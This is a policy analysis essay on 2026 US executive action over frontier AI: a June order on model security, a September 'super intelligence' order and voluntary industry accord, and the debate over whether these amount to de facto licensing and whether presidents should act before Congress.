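The request in an earlier draft was for 90 days (Defense One, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, 2026). Trump had planned to sign a broader order on May 21 but postponed it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). The final text was nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on May 22 (Pompilio, *White House Releases Executive Order on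 AI*, 2026), so any rewriting was either minor or happened before the leak. If the calls did change Trump's mind, the industry had real influence over the terms, which is some evidence that it consented to them, but also that a few people with access to the president could shape the policy privately.

Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (September 9, 2026), a group of advocates asked Trump to release it. Without the text, outsiders can't tell what the government does when a model's test results are worrying.

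The order affected companies' plans anyway. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), the law firm Skadden advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues warned business customers in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that they might get new models later.

### The September order and accord

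On September 29, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which renamed artificial intelligence "super intelligence" in official usage. The order, printed in full in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, keeps the existing legal definition of AI for now, but it gave the president's science adviser until November 28 to propose a new one for Congress to enact. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* explains that existing statutes and regulations keep their old wording. The order therefore gives agencies no new power over chips or training.

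The same day, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and attempts to hack other systems, and to have both an internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator check that monitoring. An independent committee of the company's board is to receive the reports and make sure problems get fixed. The companies will also meet to agree on standards. The accord does not protect those meetings from antitrust law, so companies that wanted to limit their training together would be safer with an agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act.

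Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that no agency supervises it and no penalty applies to a company that breaks it. The signatories didn't decide who counts as an independent auditor or what the auditor must test, and they don't have to publish the results. The Federal Trade Commission can sometimes treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice, but these promises are so general that the agency would struggle to prove a company had broken one.

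On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), it will consult AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers and religious organizations, among others. Company leaders discussed the next steps with officials in early December. The Czech news site iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* reports that the leaders promised to set up the internal teams and hire the outside auditors by the end of 2026, and that the independent committee should meet by January 31, 2027. According to thezvi's newsletter *AI #197*, OpenAI has separately agreed to some form of "embedded" evaluators.

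### What the arrangements leave out

The June order selects models by their hacking ability, and neither it nor the accord sets any rule for chips, clusters or the number of operations in a training run. A developer can consult the government while a model is still in training, but it doesn't have to tell anyone that a run is about to start.

The accord goes slightly further, because the companies promised to monitor their models "during training and deployment", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. A company that found a dangerous ability halfway through a training run might stop, but the decision would be its own, and the accord doesn't require it to tell the government.

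The accord therefore covers the domestic training run if the developer is one of the six signatories. Federal statutes give the president very little power to restrict such a run, so even an unenforceable promise is of some use. The accord barely affects the rented cluster, because the companies did not promise to check their cloud customers, and Amazon and Microsoft, the two largest cloud companies, did not sign. In an overseas data center, it would apply to a signatory's own models but not to models that foreign customers train there. Nvidia made no promise about the buyers of its chips.

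### The claim that this is licensing

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration now controls the release of the most powerful models without authority from Congress. It says officials decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. The center concedes that no single step amounts to licensing, but thinks the June order, the restriction on Anthropic and the secret framework together do.

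Its best evidence is the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI said it was starting the release with a small group of partners at the government's request and had told officials who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release.

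The administration describes its policy very differently. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), a fact sheet on the June order, contrasts Biden's "top-down" approach with the administration's work "hand-in-hand with American industry", and says the administration is not "picking winners and losers". *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) reports that the White House also denied on social media that it was overseeing AI models. At the September signing, Vice President JD Vance said he preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the message to the companies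 as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

The June order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licensing. The center calls the restriction imposed on Anthropic ten days later "a stark contradiction" of that statement. The restriction was hard to reconcile with the spirit of the order, but legally the statement covers only what that section authorizes. Another section preserves agencies' existing powers, and Commerce relied on export law for the restriction.

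A license is ordinarily a permission that the law requires. OpenAI didn't need one to release GPT-5.6, and a full launch would have broken no published rule. But the delay looks more like a response to pressure than a voluntary choice. OpenAI had planned a different release, its chief executive publicly regretted the change, and the government had just forced a competitor's model off the market. It would help to know whether any official mentioned consequences to OpenAI. Still, a single 12-day delay, after which the government stopped objecting, is weak evidence of a permanent licensing system.

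The accord came after the center published its argument, and it looks more like real consent. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the commitments "a significant positive step", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei has since published an essay on what AI legislation should include, so at least one signatory wants rules that go beyond the accord. The companies also gave up little by agreeing, because they can choose their own auditors.

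### Whether a president should act before Congress does

A president who wanted advance notice of large training runs, or a limit on them, would have to use existing statutes rather than these voluntary arrangements. The case for doing so depends on four claims: that dangerous systems may arrive before Congress passes a law, that existing powers cover the conduct that matters, that an early, imperfect rule would reduce the risk, and that officials can correct their mistakes.

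The claim about timing has good support for hacking. Ball and Frazier cite a British government test in which Anthropic's Mythos carried out, with some reliability, a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person about 20 hours. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, and six months later the country still had no federal statute on frontier models. It is much less certain how soon a model might be dangerous enough to justify stopping its training. A president can always say that a danger is too urgent for Congress, and Congress can act quickly when its members agree. It passed the 2024 law against TikTok about seven weeks after the bill was introduced. An AI law would probably take longer, because it would affect large American companies and lawmakers disagree about what to require.

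Existing powers are enough to require reports from developers but mostly not enough to stop a training run. The Institute for Law & AI concluded in 2024 that these powers couldn't support a full licensing system, although Bullock's analysis, which it published, defended compulsory reports. Ball and Frazier are more skeptical, and call the part of the Defense Production Act that contains section 705 a "potpourri" of provisions for administering the rest of the Act. Supporters can reply that reports are useful even if officials can't stop a run. But once a developer reports that it is about to start training, officials also know whom to call with an informal request, so critics who dislike private pressure have a reason to distrust even a modest reporting rule.

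#### The cost of an early rule

Supporters of an early rule can point out that BIS expected its 2024 reporting proposal to cost companies very little. Mehra of the Mercatus Center fears that such rules would slow American developers. Nobody has good evidence either way, because the proposal never took effect. The concern about investment is more convincing for sudden restrictions like the one on Fable 5, because investors will pay less for a share in a future model if they think officials could take it off the market in an evening.

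The Center for American Progress worries more about favoritism. In one of its hypothetical cases, an administration secretly gives the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election but refuses the Democrats. In another, a president blocks one company's model while letting a competitor in which his family has invested release its own. Outsiders can't rule out such cases while the standards are secret. The objection applies much less to a published rule on compute, since a threshold of 10^26 operations is the same for every company. Critics of favoritism should therefore prefer a formal reporting rule to letters and private requests, if a statute supports it.

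#### Whether mistakes can be corrected

Supporters of executive action can point to how quickly the government dropped the AI Diffusion Rule and the restriction on Fable 5. But the official who restricted Fable 5 also decided when to lift the restriction. And if presidents can undo measures in a day, a new president can undo good ones that quickly too.

Some damage would outlast the measure. Trump's tariffs led the Supreme Court to narrow the emergency powers statute for every later president. A president who tried to turn the Defense Production Act into a licensing law might get a similar ruling, or prompt Congress to cut the Act back. Either outcome would also harm the people who rely on the Act for missiles or disaster supplies.

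Executive action might also make Congress less likely to legislate. Lawmakers had little reason to hurry to replace the lapsed export control statute, for example, while presidents kept the system running under emergency powers. In 2026, however, executive action may have had the opposite effect. Four House members questioned the restriction on Anthropic within a week. Lawmakers had also introduced a Frontier Act and an AI Kill Switch Act by the time the center wrote, although recent hacking incidents involving AI models, which the center also mentions, may have mattered more. Ball and Frazier see it as an advantage that voluntary testing could prevent a compulsory system, but for the center, which wants Congress to legislate, that would be a reason to object.

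### Facts, law and who should decide

Better evidence could settle some of these disagreements. The government could publish what it knew about the flaw in Fable 5, OpenAI's records could show why it delayed GPT-5.6, and a few years of compulsory reports would show whether developers moved their training abroad to avoid reporting. Courts could settle others, such as whether section 705 covers safety tests.

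Neither would settle who ought to control the release or training of these models. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It objects to letting any president make such decisions alone and in secret, an objection that proof of Fable 5's danger wouldn't answer. It wants Congress to consider giving the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

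The administration, by contrast, wants officials and companies to work matters out between themselves. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as "in many ways a positive step" toward self-regulation but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

Some of the center's distrust is specific to Trump. The center cites his record of retaliation and his administration's long fight with Anthropic, and describes the reporting duties in Biden's order as small by comparison. Republicans called those duties an abuse of power in 2024. Both sides have accepted executive power over AI more readily when their own party held the presidency, and any power a court upholds for one president will be available to the next.
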